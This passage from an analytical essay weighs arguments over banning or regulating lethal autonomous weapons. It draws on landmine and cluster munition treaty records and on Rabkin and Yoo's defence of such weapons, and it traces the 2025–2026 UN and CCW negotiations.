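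*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* uses the history of landmines to argue that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Scharre and Lamberth, by contrast, judge the CCW's mine rules unsuccessful and find that complete bans usually hold better than rules about use. These views partly measure different things, since the great powers may accept regulations that then fail in war, and a ban may disarm its members without binding the great powers.

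The landmine figures below come from Scharre and Lamberth. The cluster munition figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) and the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), an annual report by a coalition that campaigns for the treaty.

| | Ottawa Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 164 in 2022, before the recent withdrawals | 112 in September 2026, plus 12 states that have signed but not ratified |
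| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China | United States, Russia, China |
| Stockpiles destroyed | Over 53 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |

Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any country that has joined the treaty since it was adopted in May 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in the year to mid-2026, and none of these countries belongs to the treaty. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) also reports allegations that Israel or the United States used them in Iran in 2026, which the Monitor's researchers could not verify. The treaty's members have therefore kept their promise not to use the weapon, but the treaty does not bind the countries that have recently used it.

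Perhaps the members had no use for cluster munitions anyway. Scharre and Lamberth similarly suspect that many governments gave up landmines after the Cold War because they were not using them. The cluster munitions treaty's definition also excludes some useful weapons. A shell with fewer than ten submunitions is legal if each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia insisted on terms that let it keep an artillery shell of this type.

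Even so, the 179 million destroyed submunitions would have left about 9 million live duds if armies had fired them all and 5 percent had failed to explode. Scharre and Lamberth put the failure rate at 5 to 15 percent or higher for many common types. Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and that every former producer except Argentina has joined the treaty. The treaty has also influenced some non-members. The United States changed its policy on cluster munitions in response to it, according to Scharre and Lamberth, and Israel and Cambodia have protested when others allegedly used the weapon against them.

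### The strain since the invasion of Ukraine

Recorded casualties from cluster munitions rose from 314 in 2024 to at least 1,063 in 2025, the second-highest annual total since the Monitor began counting. Of the victims whose status was known, 87 percent were civilians. Ukraine accounts for nearly all of the increase. Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions* reports 193 casualties there in 2024, and DanChurchAid's *Cluster munitions continue to harm civilians as global progress faces new challenges* (2026) reports at least 927 in 2025. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the treaty, so the rise isn't evidence that members cheat, but it does show how little the treaty protects civilians when both armies are outside it.

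The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, Particle.news reports. In November 2024 it also agreed to supply anti-personnel mines, even though Ukraine was a party to the Ottawa Convention. This is a more serious problem for defenders of bans, because a member at war accepted a weapon it had promised never to use. More cluster munitions may follow, as Human Rights Watch reported in September 2026 that the United States and Türkiye had both disclosed plans to transfer them to Ukraine. American demand has also revived production elsewhere. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States.

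Some states have left these treaties. The Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records that Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster treaty, the first by any state, took effect on 6 March 2025. Later that month, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they intended to leave the Ottawa Convention together. Finland had been considering the same step since December 2024 because of the threat from Russia, according to Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026.

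These departures support Rabkin and Yoo in one important respect, because governments that felt safe gave up a useful weapon, and several wanted it back once a neighbour that had never joined the ban became dangerous. But the governments that left did so openly, by giving notice, whereas Rabkin and Yoo expect states to cheat. The Ottawa Convention makes a withdrawing state wait six months, and longer if it is at war when the six months end. A government that expects to need mines therefore has to leave while it is still at peace, as these five did.

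A state that leaves the Ottawa Convention is still bound by the rest of international humanitarian law. The Lieber Institute's *What Is Left After Leaving Ottawa?* argues that the principles of distinction and humanity still apply, and that states can enforce them effectively without a specific ban. Rabkin and Yoo hold a similar view. But the principle of distinction already applied to mines before the convention was adopted in 1997, and armies still left tens of millions of them in the ground.

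## Does the case against a ban on "killer robots" hold?

Rabkin and Yoo also use landmines in their defence of autonomous weapons. Critics object that a robot that picks its own targets removes human decisions from killing. Rabkin and Yoo answer that armies already have weapons that need no human trigger. A landmine explodes when someone comes close, and a cruise missile follows its program to the target. By their reasoning, a robot with better sensors should be easier to accept than either.

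The cruise missile is a poor comparison, because a person normally chooses its target. The landmine is closer, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines because they go off whether a soldier or a child steps on them. The Ottawa Convention bans mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier fires by command. Its members therefore distinguished mines by whether a person decides to fire them, which makes the treaty a better precedent for supporters of a ban than for Rabkin and Yoo.

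Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, exclude mines from the discussion because, in their view, an autonomous weapon selects among possible targets, while a mine is merely triggered. This distinction separates autonomous weapons from the bad reputation of mines, but it also means that mines can't be used as evidence that autonomous weapons are nothing new. The analogy does establish the narrower point that IHL has never required a person to approve every explosion, since anti-vehicle mines and sea mines remain lawful, under restrictions.

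### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Rabkin and Yoo's main claim is that autonomous weapons may make fewer errors than human soldiers. They offer two sets of figures, one on drones and one on cars.

The drone figures come from Pakistan, where Rabkin and Yoo put the toll of American strikes from 2006 to 2015 at 2,789 militants and 158 civilians, or about one civilian for every 18 militants. Other counts of civilian deaths are higher. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, estimated between 424 and 969 from 2004 to 2018. Strikes in remote areas are hard to investigate, and investigators disagree about who was a militant.

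Even the lowest count is not evidence about autonomy, because human crews watched the targets and decided whether to fire. If anything, the figures set a higher standard for robots, which would have to do better than a remote drone operator. An operator thousands of miles away is in no physical danger and can hand over to a colleague when tired, which already avoids some of the weaknesses that make frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people. An autonomous weapon's advantage is clearest where an enemy jams the radio link or an attack comes too fast for anyone to respond.

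According to the same passage, the United States carried out 389 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, only 11 of them before January 2008. P. W. Singer, a security analyst whom Rabkin and Yoo quote as a critic, predicted that unmanned weapons would make governments more likely to use force. The increase had other causes too, including the war in Afghanistan, but it fits Singer's prediction at least as well as Rabkin and Yoo's.

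Their figures on self-driving cars are even weaker evidence. Rabkin and Yoo wrote in 2017 that Google's cars had covered more than half a million miles without an accident, while Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and suffer 32,000 deaths. At that rate of one death per 94 million miles, we would expect about 0.005 deaths in half a million miles, so ordinary drivers would almost certainly have had no fatal crash either. Self-driving cars would need to cover about 280 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

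Better data now come from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues there compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing suspected serious injury or death. At the human rate, only about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, so the finding is mostly about injuries. It is still good evidence that a machine can outperform people at a dangerous task in public.

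Unlike a car, however, which has to avoid hitting anyone, a weapon has to identify whom to hit. Soldiers also hide and disguise themselves, while other drivers seldom try to deceive a car. Engineers can learn from car crashes because police and insurers record them. After an air strike, there may be nobody to establish who the dead were, and without that information the developer can't measure the weapon's error rate.

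Perez complains that Rabkin and Yoo treat "theoretical possibilities as morally certain outcomes". This is a little harsh, because they write that robots "may" reduce errors and ask governments to weigh this against the risk of robots running amok. Perez prefers the approach of Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, who wants people and machines to work together. A person can judge whether a target is worth the civilian harm and call off an attack if conditions change. Scharre's example of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disregarded protocol when a computer wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. If people and machines together outperform either alone, evidence that robots outperform soldiers would not justify removing the human.

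### Can a machine apply the law?

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, answers 16 arguments against a ban. On distinction, Human Rights Watch points out that a soldier often has to judge intention. A man holding a rifle may be about to fire or surrender, and the soldier has to look for clues in his voice, face and posture. The group doubts that programmers could ever reproduce this judgment reliably.

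Anderson and Waxman call an earlier version of the claim "remarkable", because it covers all future technology. They have the stronger argument here. AI systems now interpret speech and images far better than they did in 2016, and a forecast about what machines will never do is a weak basis for a permanent treaty. But supporters can defend a ban without that forecast, by arguing that nobody has yet shown such weapons to be reliable against enemies who are trying to fool them, and that states could amend the treaty if someone did.

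The objection about proportionality is harder to answer. The usual test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, given what could be known at the time. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon decides earlier, based on predictions of how it will behave. Suppose the weapon searches for a missile launcher for six hours and finds it beside a road that has since filled with refugees. Someone must have decided in advance how the weapon would weigh those refugees against the launcher, by setting a limit or training it on examples.

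This is awkward for Rabkin and Yoo, who prefer standards to rules because the people who apply a standard know the circumstances. With an autonomous weapon, engineers make much of the decision in advance, without knowing the circumstances. In that respect its software resembles a treaty drafted in advance, which Rabkin and Yoo distrust. They could reply that a commander can reduce the problem by using the weapon only for a short time and in a small area with few civilians.

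Human Rights Watch rejects that reply. Defenders of autonomous weapons often describe attacks in deserts or under the sea, but the organisation argues that armies rarely limit a weapon to such cases once they have it. Supporters of cluster munitions also described lone targets in empty deserts, but armies used the munitions widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

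Missile defence is a counterexample. Anderson and Waxman cite the American Patriot and Aegis systems and Israel's Iron Dome. Armed forces generally use these systems to shoot down incoming weapons, with human operators supervising and able to intervene. Limits on what a weapon targets and where it is used can evidently work, at least where the military has no strong reason to go beyond them.

Human Rights Watch has moved towards such limits. In 2016 it insisted on an absolute ban. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva on 1 September, welcomes a draft that combines prohibitions with regulations and calls this structure "a valuable framework". Some of Rabkin and Yoo's objections to a total ban therefore do not apply to what campaigners now ask for.

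### Who answers for a mistake?

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that the commander who deploys one remains responsible for what it does. Human Rights Watch agrees that commanders are responsible if they meant the weapon to kill civilians, but it is concerned about attacks that nobody intended or foresaw.

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no such state of mind. The commander did not order the particular attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But the robot has committed no crime in the legal sense, and the commander cannot punish it. The programmer did not intend the deaths. The victims' families could try to sue, but the US government is presumptively immune from such claims, and its contractors are protected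 if they followed the government's specifications and did not mislead it.

Much of this gap already exists. If a guided missile goes astray because a fin breaks, there is often no one to convict, and a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war criminal. The state may still owe compensation under international law. Human Rights Watch's argument therefore shows that autonomous weapons could make an old problem much more common. Unlike one soldier's bad judgment, the same fault could also be present in thousands of copies of a weapon.

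Instead of a ban, states could make it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon without adequate testing, or to use it outside the conditions for which it was tested. Commanders would then answer for their own decision to use the weapon. Such a law would help only if prosecutors could obtain the test records, which governments like to keep secret.

### Dignity

The campaign's other main objection does not depend on error rates, so figures about drones or cars cannot answer it. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that autonomous weapons violate human dignity as well as the rights to life and to a remedy. On this view, letting a machine decide to kill someone is wrong even if the target is lawful, because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

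Human Rights Watch gives the objection a legal basis in the Martens Clause, a passage in AP I and older treaties. When no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and that there are few gaps. It is also unclear whose conscience counts, since governments disagree sharply about these weapons.

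The moral argument for a ban also has difficulties. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider the worth of each person who may be there, yet few people say that artillery violates dignity. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians, defenders of a ban would also have to explain why more civilians should die so that a human can make the decision. The argument is strongest against machines that pick out individual people to kill, and has little force against machines that shoot down rockets.

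### Anderson and Waxman's middle position

Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban but want governments to start building restraints now. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, published in The New Republic, they argue that a treaty would not hold back the states most likely to abuse the weapons and would deny everyone else the means to defend against them. They also think it would be morally wrong to give up technology that might spare civilians before anyone knows what it can do. Rabkin and Yoo agree with them on these points.

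They differ in how much they rely on existing law. Anderson and Waxman stress that IHL already governs every weapon. They want the United States to set high standards for distinguishing military targets from civilians and avoiding excessive civilian harm, and to explain publicly how it tests weapons against those standards. Allies would then develop common standards.

Yoo and Rabkin's main reason for opposing a ban is that autonomy develops by degrees. One version of a system might find a target and wait for a person to approve the attack. A later version might attack unless someone vetoes it. Another might act alone but require approval when it detects civilians. A ban has to draw a line somewhere on this scale, and any software update can move a weapon across it.

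This is a serious drafting problem, but Anderson and Waxman's alternative has it too, since a shared standard also has to specify how much human control is enough. Their proposal depends heavily on governments judging themselves in public, which armies at war are reluctant to do. It also begins with like-minded countries, so it offers no obvious way to restrain Russia. Its advantage over Rabkin and Yoo's approach is that states would set some limits before the weapons became routine.

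### Use in war so far

There is now less time for that. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone while operating without human control.

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports the use of AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "AI-assisted" is a broad term that can include weapons for which a person still approves each attack. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armies have in a few instances used drones that can strike independently, but not yet widely.

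The vagueness of these reports supports Rabkin and Yoo's doubts about verification. A drone that waits for approval can look the same as one that doesn't, and the wreckage may not show which mode it was in. Inspectors would probably need access to software and mission records.

### The talks in Geneva

Most governments want some kind of agreement. On 6 November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full assembly adopted it on 1 December. In the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the assembly asks the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", so this was not a vote for a ban. The assembly also accepts that new technologies could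 help protect civilians in some circumstances, which is Rabkin and Yoo's central hope.

The CCW's expert group agreed on those elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The non-binding text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that IHL applies. It requires human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, and includes measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability.

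Russia and the United States joined this consensus. At the same meeting, Russia said that human control was important but each state should decide how to exercise it, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued, much as Rabkin and Yoo do, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The American delegation praised the text and asked for several more years of work, during which states would share information about their own practice. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

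The CCW's review conference in November faced the question of whether to start those negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed doing so, and a wider group of 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

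Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The United States had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Pentagon the month before. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

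Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it is detailed. Under the draft at about two in the morning on 21 November, states were to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference agreed to continue until 2028 without deciding whether the result will be binding.

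Rabkin and Yoo predicted that states with the most to gain from these weapons would refuse to give them up, and so far they have been right. The September text, in which the leading military powers agreed that human judgment and control are necessary, is harder for them to explain. They had hoped that "taking humans out of the firing decision" might make war more humane. The text's wording is loose enough to be a standard of the kind they favour, but diplomats wrote it before these weapons were in wide use.

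Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. Not all supporters agree. In September, South Africa called for negotiations but warned against moving the discussions outside the CCW, because splitting them across several forums could deepen divisions.
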